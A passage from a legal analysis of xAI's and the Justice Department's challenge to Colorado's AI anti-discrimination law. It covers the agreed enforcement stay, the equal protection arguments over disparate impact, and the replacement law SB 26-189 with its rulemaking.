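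Clause 3 cancels the 16 June scheduling conference and suspends all other deadlines until the court rules on xAI's motion. These include the 12 June deadline for Weiser's answer to the complaint, so Colorado has not had to respond in court to any of xAI's claims.

**Clause 4** denies the first version of the motion as moot, because the revised one had replaced it.

### An example with dates

Weiser scheduled a hearing on his proposed rules for 26 October 2026, and SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). To illustrate with invented adoption and ruling dates, he could adopt the final rules on 15 December, xAI could use all 28 days the order allows, and a judge could rule on 1 April.

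| Date | Event | Can the attorney general act on a violation that occurs on this date? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Weiser adopts final rules, which starts the 28 days | The new law is not yet in effect |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 26-189 takes effect | No |
| 12 January 2027 | Last day for xAI to file its motion | No |
| 1 April 2027 | A judge rules on the motion, which starts the 14 days | No |
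| 15 April 2027 | Last day that clause 1 covers | No |
| 16 April 2027 | First day after the pause | Yes, unless the judge has granted an injunction that applies |

Under the order as written, the attorney general could never pursue a bank for breaking the new law on 10 February, but he could pursue it for doing the same thing on 20 April. The bank would still have had a legal duty to comply in February, because Chung paused only the law's enforcement.

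So far xAI has asked only for an order that protects itself. If the judge granted only that on 1 April, xAI would stay protected after 15 April, but the bank would not.

Chung did not say what happens if xAI never files its motion. The 14 days begin with a ruling on that motion, so read literally, the ban on enforcement would continue indefinitely. That is unlikely in practice. Clause 2 states that xAI "shall" file, so if it missed the deadline, Colorado could ask the court to lift the pause or dismiss xAI's claims. xAI could also drop its suit without Weiser's consent, because he has not yet answered the complaint. A pause of this kind normally ends with the case, but the United States is now a party and might try to continue. It and Colorado could then disagree over whether the pause was still in force.

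The order would also continue indefinitely if the attorney general never adopted final rules, because the 28 days would never start. Weiser's term ends in January 2027, and his successor will inherit the case and the order because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity.

### Why this was an agreed stay

Chung granted the pause under a test that Colorado's federal judges use when deciding whether to put a case on hold. He found that a pause would not harm xAI, which had agreed to it, or people outside the case, and that it would spare the parties the cost of litigating, save the court's time and serve the public interest. His reasons did not concern whether SB 24-205 was constitutional.

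To get a preliminary injunction, xAI would have had to show that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without one, and that an injunction was fair to both sides and in the public interest. Chung made no finding on xAI's chances of winning, and nobody had asked him to. Under federal law, a magistrate judge like Chung can decide a contested motion for an injunction only if the parties consent to have a magistrate judge decide the case, and the docket shows that not all of them had consented.

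*Colorado's impending AI law thrown into more doubt by court ruling* nonetheless calls the order a temporary restraining order, which a judge issues in an emergency to prevent immediate harm, often before the other side can respond. xAI never requested one. Cole wrote that Domenico granted the pause within hours on 24 April, but Domenico only referred the request to Chung that day. *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law approved* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, correctly describes the order in its headline as the approval of an agreement.

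Clause 1 is easily mistaken for an injunction because it has much the same effect. It is a court order, and the attorney general could be in contempt if he ignored it. The difference is that Weiser agreed to it, so xAI and the Justice Department got a halt to enforcement without having to prove anything. Weiser gave up little, since he had already said he would not enforce the law until the rules were finished.

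It was also not a win for the federal government. On its own, the department obtained only permission to join the case, which it had a statutory right to do. As of mid-November, Clearinghouse listed no prevailing party and no relief granted.

### Whether the order protects only xAI

ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* (2026) describes the pause too narrowly, as a promise not to investigate or take enforcement action against xAI. In clause 1 of the order, Chung barred enforcement over "alleged violations" of the law without saying whose, and xAI's name appears in the clause only to identify the motion that will end the pause. The parties could have limited the clause with the words "against xAI", which xAI used in its complaint to limit a request to itself.

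Weiser's statement in the motion also suggests that the pause was not limited to xAI, because he said that he did not intend to enforce the law at all until the rules were complete. The clause also covers all of SB 24-205, including the duties of deployers. A pause for xAI alone would not have needed to cover those duties, since xAI says they do not apply to it.

The better reading of clause 1 is that it protects every company covered by SB 24-205 or its replacement. Courts usually grant relief only to the parties before them, a principle the Supreme Court strengthened in *Trump v. CASA*. But that case was about orders that judges had imposed on a government that opposed them, and a state can agree to more than a judge could impose.

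Other companies' protection is less secure than xAI's. Under Rule 71 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, someone outside a case can enforce an order that grants them relief, so a bank or an employer might be able to enforce clause 1 against the attorney general. But it would have no say if the parties agreed to narrow the clause or end it early. The clause also does not affect other laws, so Colorado can still enforce its general civil rights statutes against a company whose AI discriminates.

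### The docket since April

Very little has happened in the case since the order. The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated on 16 November 2026, has 25 numbered entries. Of these, 24 are from April, and the other is a lawyer's 2 October request to withdraw from the case. By mid-November, xAI had not amended its complaint or filed a motion for a preliminary injunction. The complaint still challenges a law that Colorado has repealed.

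xAI had not missed its deadline at that point. Even if Weiser had adopted his rules on the day of the October hearing, the motion would not have been due until 23 November, and every day he took beyond that moved the deadline back by a day. It is unclear whether he had adopted them by early December. For the attorney general to be free to enforce SB 26-189 from its first day, 1 January 2027, a judge would have to rule on xAI's motion by 17 December, or the parties would have to agree to end the pause early.

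## The argument that Colorado's law required and permitted discrimination

The Justice Department made two equal protection claims in its complaint against SB 24-205. It argued that Colorado would have forced companies to discriminate by requiring them to prevent unequal results, and that the law's diversity exception let companies discriminate on purpose. Because of the agreed stay, Weiser has not yet had to answer either claim, so Colorado's side has to come from the text of the law and older cases.

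### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and strict scrutiny

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, as when an employer throws out a résumé because the applicant is Black. Disparate impact requires no intent. It can occur when an employer requires a high school diploma of every applicant and the rule turns away a larger share of Black applicants than white ones.

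The Equal Protection Clause limits governments, not private companies, and it covers only intentional discrimination. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a police entrance test was not unconstitutional just because Black applicants failed it more often. The department therefore must show that Colorado itself caused or approved intentional discrimination by the companies it regulated.

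When a government treats people differently by race, judges apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that it has a compelling goal and a narrowly tailored way to reach it, and it usually loses. The test is somewhat easier for the government to pass when it distinguishes by sex, and very easy when it distinguishes by age or disability. SB 24-205 named twelve traits, so an argument based on race and sex cannot apply to the whole law.

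Liability for disparate impact comes from statutes, mainly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), workers challenged a power company that required manual laborers to have a diploma and pass two intelligence tests. The workers did not contest an appeals court's finding that there was no discriminatory purpose, as the Supreme Court (2015) recounted in *Inclusive Communities*, a housing case. They still won, because the company could not show that its requirements were related to how well people did the job.

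Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's lawyers described how a case now proceeds in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statute:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
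2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

### A hiring example

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to choose applicants for interviews, and the tool picks 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rate for Black applicants is then 70% of the rate for white applicants (0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70). Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, is generally evidence of a disparate impact. If the tool were equally likely to pick people from either group, a difference this large would occur by chance only one or two times in a hundred.

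The ratio does not prove a violation, because the company could still show that the tool picks people who do the job well. SB 24-205 did not adopt the four-fifths guideline or any other numerical threshold.

To get above 0.80 with the same 102 interviews, the company would have to pick at least 46 Black applicants and at most 56 white ones, so four interviews would go to different people. It could try to close the gap or defend the tool as it is.

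| What the company does | Does race affect how it builds or chooses the tool? | Does the applicant's own race count? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the tool and documents that its scores predict job performance | No | No |
| Drops a penalty for gaps in employment that does not help predict performance | Only if the racial gap is a reason for the change | No |
| Compares equally accurate models and uses the one with the smallest racial gap | Yes | No |
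| Retrains the model with a mathematical penalty for unequal selection rates | Yes | No, if the model does not use race when it scores people |
| Sets a lower passing score for Black applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Reserves some interviews for Black applicants | Yes | Yes |

Lower passing scores and reserved interviews are disparate treatment on any view. Congress banned race-based cutoff scores on employment tests in 1991, so a company that used them would probably break federal law whatever Colorado required. Keeping a sound tool is not discrimination under the department's theory. The dispute is over the three changes in the middle of the table, in which the company may respond to a racial gap but scores every applicant by the same rule.

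### The claim that Colorado compelled discrimination

The department's first claim depends on six premises:

1. SB 24-205 made companies responsible for unintentional disparities in the results of their AI systems.
2. Almost every system produces some disparity.
3. To avoid liability, companies would adjust their systems to remove the disparities.
4. Adjusting a system because of its results by race or sex is intentional discrimination.
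5. A state may not pressure private companies into discrimination that the Constitution would forbid the state to commit itself.
6. Colorado did not have a strong enough justification to pass strict scrutiny, or the easier test for sex.

The department directed this argument mostly at deployers' duties, which xAI did not challenge. According to Clearinghouse's excerpt from the complaint, the department argued that the law "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI" and that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

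This could cause the department some trouble, because the Supreme Court held in *Town of Chester v. Laroe Estates* (2017) that someone who intervenes in a case to seek relief the plaintiff isn't seeking must show an injury of their own. A judge might ask how Colorado's rules for employers and banks would injure the United States.

### Whether the law required equal outcomes

Colorado can reply that SB 24-205 required reasonable care, not equal results. A company could have used the tool in the example legally if it had assessed the risks properly and the gap was not "unlawful". If that word referred to existing law, an employer that could justify its tool under Title VII would have faced little additional legal risk under SB 24-205. Companies also had a defense if they found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized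 framework for managing AI risk.

Two other clauses help Colorado. Under one, nothing in the law restricted a company's ability to comply with federal law. Under the other, the law imposed no obligation that "adversely affects the rights or freedoms of a person". Since Title VII forbids employers to choose people by race, Colorado could argue that its own law never required them to. The ban on algorithmic discrimination also protected everyone. Its definition covered an employer that set a lower passing score for Black applicants, because the employer would be treating white applicants differently because of their race.

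The department's best evidence on this point is that deployers had to review each high-risk system at least once a year "to ensure" that it was "not causing algorithmic discrimination". The department could describe this duty as a demand for results. A deployer that found such discrimination had 90 days to report it to the attorney general. It is hard to see how a company could do this review without counting results by race and sex, and it would have known that the attorney general might ask for its records.

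A judge would have to decide what "unlawful" meant before deciding whether the law punished disparities in themselves. Colorado's reading seems better, because the department's reading makes the word almost redundant. But a cautious company might not have wanted to rely on a judge agreeing.

### Whether companies would have responded by using race

The Office of Legal Counsel wrote that nearly every job qualification or hiring process has a disparate impact on some protected group. That is plausible, and with twelve protected traits, an employer would almost certainly find a gap in selection rates for at least one. In a small group of applicants, such a gap may mean very little. If a tool picks 6 of 10 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants for interviews, the Black selection rate is 0.67 times the white rate, but the rates would be equal if one interview went to a Black applicant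 instead of a white one.

A company would not necessarily adjust its system by race. In the hiring example, dropping the penalty for gaps in employment might change the picks to 55 white and 47 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.85. The company would then meet the four-fifths guideline without looking at any applicant's race, and it would have a better reason for each rejection. It could instead keep the tool as it is and defend it.

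These alternatives matter because the department challenged the law before anyone had enforced it. Under *United States v. Salerno* (1987), a party asking a court to strike down a whole law ordinarily must show that it would be invalid in all circumstances. The law would seem to be valid for an employer that could comply with a race-neutral change. The department would have to argue that the pressure itself is unconstitutional, even if some companies resist it.

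There is no evidence of how companies would have behaved under SB 24-205, because it never took effect. The best real example of the pressure is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a Supreme Court case about the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut. In 2003, 118 firefighters took exams for promotion, and some people threatened a disparate impact lawsuit if the city used the results, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), notes that minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates.

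The city threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that the city had committed disparate treatment under Title VII. An employer could take such a step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and New Haven had none. The case helps the department because it shows an employer making a race-based decision out of fear of a lawsuit, but it also helps Colorado because Title VII already provided a remedy when employers overreact.

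### Whether a race-neutral change can be discrimination

Most of the first claim depends on whether a company may close a racial gap with a rule that ignores each applicant's race. If it may, Colorado can argue that its law left companies a lawful way to comply. The department needs to show that many such rules are discrimination too.

Justice Antonin Scalia made the basic argument in his separate opinion in *Ricci*. Disparate impact laws, Scalia (2009) wrote, often require employers to consider the racial outcomes of their policies and to make decisions because of those outcomes. He accepted that the laws do not require quotas, but he did not think this was a sufficient defense. In his view, an employer that designs its hiring practices to produce the same result as a quota still discriminates on purpose, "just one step up the chain". But Scalia wrote only for himself, so his opinion does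 not bind other courts.

The Office of Legal Counsel applied this reasoning to race-neutral changes generally, writing that they are intentional discrimination when "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". On this view, a company that drops the employment-gap penalty to interview more Black applicants has discriminated against white applicants, but it would have done nothing wrong if it had dropped the penalty because it was useless.

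The cases the office cited support such a broad rule less than they appear to. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights decision, the Supreme Court wrote that strict scrutiny applies if race "played a role" in a government decision. But a hiring tool that ignores race does not sort people directly, as voting districts do. The office also cited Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear *Coalition for TJ*. Alito's view did not prevail, and the refusal left in place an appeals court ruling that upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy.

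Earlier decisions allow employers more freedom. The majority in *Ricci* wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven erred by discarding the results after people had studied for the exam and taken it. A company that adjusts an AI tool before using it is more like an employer designing a test than like New Haven. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court also accepted that housing authorities may pursue diversity by race-neutral means.

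The office's rule is also hard to reconcile with the rest of its opinion. The opinion would allow a worker to win a disparate impact case by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact. An employer that adopts the alternative to avoid losing such a case has changed its practice at least partly because of the practice's racial effects. If that were discrimination, the employer could be liable both for refusing the change and for making it. The rule therefore needs an exception for changes that do not disadvantage the employer, and that exception would cover dropping a useless penalty.

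In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the admissions programs of Harvard and the University of North Carolina because they gave weight to individual applicants' race. Under that decision, a state clearly could not require a lower passing score for Black applicants. But the Court did not decide whether an institution may replace one neutral rule with another because of the rules' effects on different groups.

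The department's argument is strongest against retraining a model with a penalty for unequal selection rates. The company then gives up some accuracy, if necessary, to bring the rates closer together, so it can hardly claim to be only removing a useless barrier. The argument is much weaker against dropping a factor that does not predict performance. Its strength against comparing equally accurate models is somewhere in between, and none of the cases above settles that question.

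### The long history of federal disparate impact law

Colorado's broader objection is that if pressure to avoid unequal results were enough to make a law unconstitutional, Title VII would seem to be unconstitutional too, along with similar state laws. Federal law has included disparate impact liability since *Griggs* in 1971, Congress endorsed it in 1991, and the Supreme Court extended it to housing in *Inclusive Communities*. The Court explained there that a civil rights law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of an action and this reading fits the law's purpose.

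Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg saw no such conflict in her *Ricci* dissent. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Disparate Treatment and Equal Protection* quotes her as calling the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact "twin pillars" of Title VII that serve the same goal. Justice Clarence Thomas took nearly the opposite view in his *Inclusive Communities* dissent, where he argued, according to the Federalist Society's summary, that the Court had misread Title VII in *Griggs*.

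A practice can last a long time without a court ruling on whether it is constitutional. The *Ricci* majority decided the case under Title VII and left the equal protection question open. Scalia wrote that the Court had only postponed the "evil day" when it would have to answer that question, which he conceded was "not an easy one".

As a possible compromise, he suggested that disparate impact might be constitutional as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination that a worker cannot prove directly. But he worried that Title VII went further, because an employer could not defend itself just by proving that its motives were innocent. The Court gave some weight to the same worry in *Inclusive Communities*. It kept disparate impact liability but warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions", and it told lower courts to require a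 clear causal link between the policy and the disparity.

### The department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, about six weeks after the Justice Department joined the Colorado case, its Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the commission's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The department described this as a step toward carrying out Executive Order 14281, in which Trump had rejected much of disparate impact liability. In December 2025 the department had removed disparate impact from its own rules under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money.

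The office did not conclude that Title VII itself is unconstitutional. It read the statute as Scalia had suggested, as a tool for finding practices that are likely to hide intentional discrimination, and set three limits:

- The employer needs only a rational business purpose for the practice. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively related to the job.
- The worker must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, and not some outside factor or another of the employer's practices.
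- The worker must identify an alternative that has less impact and serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

In the hiring example, the ratio of 0.70 would generally lead the EEOC, under the 1978 guidelines, to ask whether the company had done a validation study, a formal test of whether the tool predicts job performance. The office counted 34 "essential" pieces of documentation for one type of study. Under the office's new reading, the company could keep the tool if its scores had a plausible connection to the job. A rejected applicant would have to find the cause of the gap and then prove that a fairer tool would work just as well.

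The cause may be especially hard to find in an AI model, which can combine hundreds of details in ways that even its developer does not fully understand. Title VII allows a court to treat the whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts. The office did not discuss how that rule would apply to AI, but the rule would probably let an applicant challenge the tool as a whole.

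The office's reading of *Griggs* is strained. It argued that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent and still ruled against it, reasoning that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not just the motives behind them.

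*Callais* gives the office better support. The Voting Rights Act also refers to discriminatory results, and courts had applied it that way for decades, but the Supreme Court held that the act "imposes liability only when the circumstances give rise to a strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The Court may be willing to narrow other results-based civil rights laws too. On the day the opinion came out, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, called the issue Scalia had raised "primed for resolution".

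For now, the opinion is only the executive branch's view. It binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It also leaves private lawsuits and state disparate impact laws in place, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). A judge in Colorado could find its reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

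The opinion could help or hurt the department's case. It supports the argument that disparate impact rules push companies toward decisions based on race, and SB 24-205 did not state any of the office's three limits. But the office read Title VII narrowly to keep it constitutional, and Colorado could ask for the same treatment. If "unlawful" impact meant only what existing law validly forbids, any limits on Title VII would also apply to hiring tools under SB 24-205. Colorado's courts have the final say on what a state law means, so a federal judge who was unsure could ask the Colorado Supreme Court how to interpret it.

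### Pressure and justification

The rule that a state may not make private parties discriminate is well established. In *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), the Supreme Court struck down a Louisville ordinance that barred Black people from moving to mostly white blocks, and white people from moving to mostly Black ones. In *Anderson v. Martin* (1964), it struck down a Louisiana law that put each candidate's race on the ballot, because the state was encouraging voters to choose by race. The department can cite *Anderson* to show that a state can break the rule without directly ordering anyone to discriminate.

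But both laws dealt explicitly with race and had no purpose apart from it. SB 24-205 forbade discrimination against any group, and a company might be tempted to discriminate against one group for fear of being accused of discriminating against another. Any law against discrimination creates some of this temptation. An employer worried about being sued for refusing to hire women might hire a few just to raise their numbers, but few people think this makes the ban on sex discrimination unconstitutional. The department would have to show that Colorado's law created much more pressure to discriminate, or that companies had no practical way to comply without using race or sex.

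If a judge agreed, Colorado would have to justify the pressure. It could argue that preventing unlawful discrimination is a compelling goal. But the Office of Legal Counsel read the recent cases as allowing race-based remedies only for "specific, identified instances of past discrimination" that violated the law, and SB 24-205 required no such finding. Colorado would probably lose at this stage as to race, so its case depends on winning one of the earlier arguments. It would have a better chance as to sex.

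### The claim that Colorado permitted discrimination

The Justice Department's second claim concerns the diversity exception, which covered systems used only to bring in more applicants, customers or participants. The argument has four premises:

1. The exception covered some cases in which a company treats people differently because of race or sex.
2. By exempting them, Colorado authorized intentional discrimination.
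3. Authorizing discrimination is an act of the state that a court must examine under strict scrutiny, or under the easier test for sex.
4. Diversity and redress for historical discrimination are not sufficient justifications.

Colorado can answer that the exception was about outreach, such as inviting more women to apply for engineering jobs. Such an invitation would not take a job from any man.

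That answer is convincing for applicants but less so for customers and participants. A bank's customers include the people whose loans it has approved, so a bank that used AI to approve more Black borrowers could claim that the exception allowed this as a way to expand its "customer pool." A training program expands its pool of participants by admitting people. If it has only 50 places, it cannot admit someone to increase diversity without turning someone else away. A judge could read the exception to exclude these cases, but the wording does not clearly do so.

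Even then, the exception did not necessarily authorize private discrimination. It only removed certain conduct from SB 24-205's definition of algorithmic discrimination, and other laws could still forbid that conduct. The legislature stated that the law did not affect anyone's other legal rights or claims, so a borrower denied a loan because of race could still sue under federal lending law.

The department could reply with *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967). California voters had amended the state constitution to protect property owners' right to refuse to sell or rent to anyone they chose, and the Supreme Court held that this unconstitutionally involved the state in private racial discrimination. Colorado's exception was far narrower, and California's amendment overrode the state's existing fair housing laws. But under *Reitman*, a state can violate equal protection by giving private discrimination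 special protection. Colorado also exempted discrimination according to its purpose, which makes the exception look less like an ordinary gap in a statute.

If strict scrutiny applied, Colorado would be in a weak position. In *Harvard*, the Supreme Court found that the benefits the universities expected from diversity were too vague for a judge to measure, and objected that their programs had no logical end point. Colorado's exception had no end date either. A company could rely on it to redress "historical discrimination" without identifying any past violation, its own or anyone else's. The ruling therefore helps the department much more here than in its argument about compelled discrimination.

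But the second claim would probably not invalidate the whole law. When an exception is unconstitutional, a court can often strike it and keep the rest. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck an exception for government debt collectors from a federal ban on robocalls and left the ban in force. If a judge did the same in Colorado, companies would keep all their duties and lose one exemption. To remove those duties, the department would have to win its claim about compelled discrimination.

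### What a judge would have to decide

Some of these premises depend on how Colorado law is interpreted. A judge would have to decide which impacts were "unlawful" and whether a bank could use the diversity exception when approving loans. The judge would probably decide these questions first, because federal judges try not to rule on the Constitution if a reasonable reading of a statute makes it unnecessary. A narrow reading on both points could defeat most of the department's case without a decision on whether disparate impact laws are constitutional.

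How strong the pressure is depends partly on facts that neither side has had occasion to present evidence about. The department could offer testimony from employers and developers about how they planned to comply, and Colorado could offer evidence of race-neutral methods that work.

The judge would reach the two hardest constitutional questions only if the department got past these points. The first is whether a company discriminates when it changes a neutral rule because of the rule's effects on different groups, and the second is whether a state authorizes discrimination by exempting it from a new law. A ruling for the department on the first question could have effects far beyond AI, since employers have used the same reasoning to revise written tests and job requirements since *Griggs*.

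As of mid-November 2026, no judge had decided any of these questions in the Colorado case.

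## Colorado's replacement law and what is left of the case

Governor Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, twenty days after the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit. The new law drops the two provisions the department challenged, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exception. It instead requires businesses to tell people when software influences an important decision about them and to give them a way to contest a bad result. The department's case will probably end without a ruling on its equal protection claims, though xAI may still be able to challenge parts of the new law.

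### What SB 26-189 covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or recommendation, that someone uses in a decision about an individual. Companies have duties only if the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means its output must be more than a minor factor in the decision and must affect the outcome.

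The law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. SB 24-205 also covered legal services. The legislature excluded advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention, and it exempted most health care providers and insurers except when they act as employers. The law has no exemption for small organizations, and it also applies to nonprofits, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) pointed out.

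The new test excludes some everyday uses that the old one probably covered, such as a recruiter relying on a chatbot's summary of a résumé. A tool that only summarizes information for a person to review is now exempt. If the chatbot also scored applicants from 1 to 10 and the recruiter interviewed only those who scored above 7, the law would apply.

A separate exemption covers a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use.

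### The duties that legislators dropped and kept

Developers must give deployers instructions for monitoring the system and a description of its intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and categories of training data. They must also tell deployers about major updates. They no longer have to publish statements about discrimination on their websites.

Deployers must notify people before using a covered system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The person can then ask for the system's name, its developer and the sources of the personal data it used.

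The person can also correct factual errors and request a review by a trained reviewer with authority to change the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct does not cover scores or predictions, so a rejected borrower could fix a wrong income figure but not demand a different credit score.

SB 24-205 contained versions of most of these notices and rights. Legislators removed the parts that directly concerned discrimination, including the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The table compares the two laws on the features the department attacked.

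| Feature | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for unintended disparities | "Algorithmic discrimination" included unlawful "impact" | No such definition; existing anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None |
| Assessing the risk of discrimination | Risk management program and impact assessments | None |
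| Monitoring results | Annual review "to ensure" that a system was not discriminating | None |
| Response to discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | None |
| Diversity exception | Yes | No |

Discrimination with AI is still illegal in Colorado. Under section 6-1-1707 of the new law, developers and deployers "may be held liable" under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws for decisions that a covered system materially influenced. A court would divide the fault between them. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to.

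The legislature also voided contract terms that shift this liability. If a court found a software vendor 70% at fault for a discriminatory hiring decision, the vendor could not use its contract to make the employer pay that share.

### Enforcement and the start date

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If he thinks a company can fix a violation, he generally has to send it a notice first and give it 60 days to make the fix. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The requirement to give companies time to fix violations expires at the start of 2030.

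The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need less than half of one additional employee. That is very little for a year in which the department must write the rules and start enforcing them.

The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says that date holds "unless delayed" by xAI's lawsuit. A judge could delay the law with an injunction, but the agreed stay postpones only its enforcement.

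The legislature made a few provisions of the new act effective immediately, mostly those on rulemaking, and postponed the rest to 1 January. The clause that repeals SB 24-205 is not among the immediate provisions. Read literally, the old law's duties began on 30 June and last until the end of 2026, even though legislators voted in May to repeal them. This has made no practical difference so far, because only the attorney general could enforce the old law and the agreed stay bars him from doing so.

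### The attorney general's rules

The legislature ordered the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on notices after an adverse decision and on the rights to correction and human review. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, Weiser's office took informal comments until 13 July, filed draft rules on 11 August and set a public hearing for 26 October. The rules also cover the Chatbot Safety Act (HB 26-1263), a separate 2026 law that sets protections for chatbot users, especially minors.

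The hardest question for Weiser's office was how to tell whether software "materially influenced" a decision. In August it asked the public to choose between two tests, and the choice could determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions*.

The office had chosen a test by 6 October, when it issued a revised draft. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the rules would presume material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was "consistent with" it. If a recruiter read an application carefully, saw that the software recommended rejection and rejected the applicant, the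 rules would presume that the software influenced her. Her employer could rebut this with evidence that she had reviewed the application independently.

Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter and an accurate tool will often agree. He has a point, since the statute requires the output to affect the outcome. But without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking, while the employer holds most of the evidence. The legislature also expressly allowed the attorney general to use presumptions for this purpose.

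The Chamber also objected to a rule that would make deployers name the sources of personal data, including individual data brokers. It wants deployers to disclose only categories of sources.

The Chamber also objected to the timing, asking for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them. Weiser's office had offered only to focus its enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw noted that this offer would not bind the office later. Technology and banking groups also objected to the short timetable at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

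Consumer groups worried that the rules were too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments that called the rules a positive step but pointed to provisions that deployers could use to escape responsibility. Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, made the same point in her testimony at the October hearing.

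The two sides are arguing about a much narrower law than the one they fought over in 2024. Consumer Reports supported SB 24-205 that year and wanted legislators to strengthen it before it took effect. In *Colorado AI Act finally signed into law*, the CHRO Association, a group for human resources executives, describes the final version as "drastically scaled back" but says its notice requirements are still significant.

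Civil rights groups helped negotiate the framework behind the new law. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) places them with labor groups on one side of the talks and reports that Polis described the final support as unanimous. That suggests they accepted the framework as a compromise, but it does not show that they preferred it to the old law or that they support the final text, which does not require companies to look for discrimination before someone complains.

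Weiser had not issued final rules by the October hearing, and it is unclear whether he had by early December. The draft rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the law.

### Whether the federal intervention caused the repeal

The federal government's decision to join the lawsuit in April probably did not cause Colorado to repeal the law in May, because state officials had already sought to change or delay it. When Polis signed SB 24-205 in 2024, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. On 5 May 2025 he and Weiser joined other Colorado Democrats in a letter asking the legislature to delay the law until January 2027, Cole reported.

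Legislators tried twice in 2025 to change the law. They abandoned a replacement bill, SB 25-318, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Colorado AI Act Working Group Revision 2026* (2026), and could agree only on a delay at the August special session. Polis assembled a working group in October, before Trump signed his order, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026).

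The working group's draft is the best evidence against the claim. The group published it on 17 March 2026, 23 days before xAI sued and 38 days before the department intervened. According to Cole, the draft dropped both the diversity exception and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The department was therefore attacking provisions that Polis had already agreed to remove.

Legislators kept most of the draft's main features, including the 30-day explanation, human review and the start date of 1 January 2027. One change made after the department joined the case was slightly tougher on companies, cutting the time they have to cure a violation from 90 days to 60.

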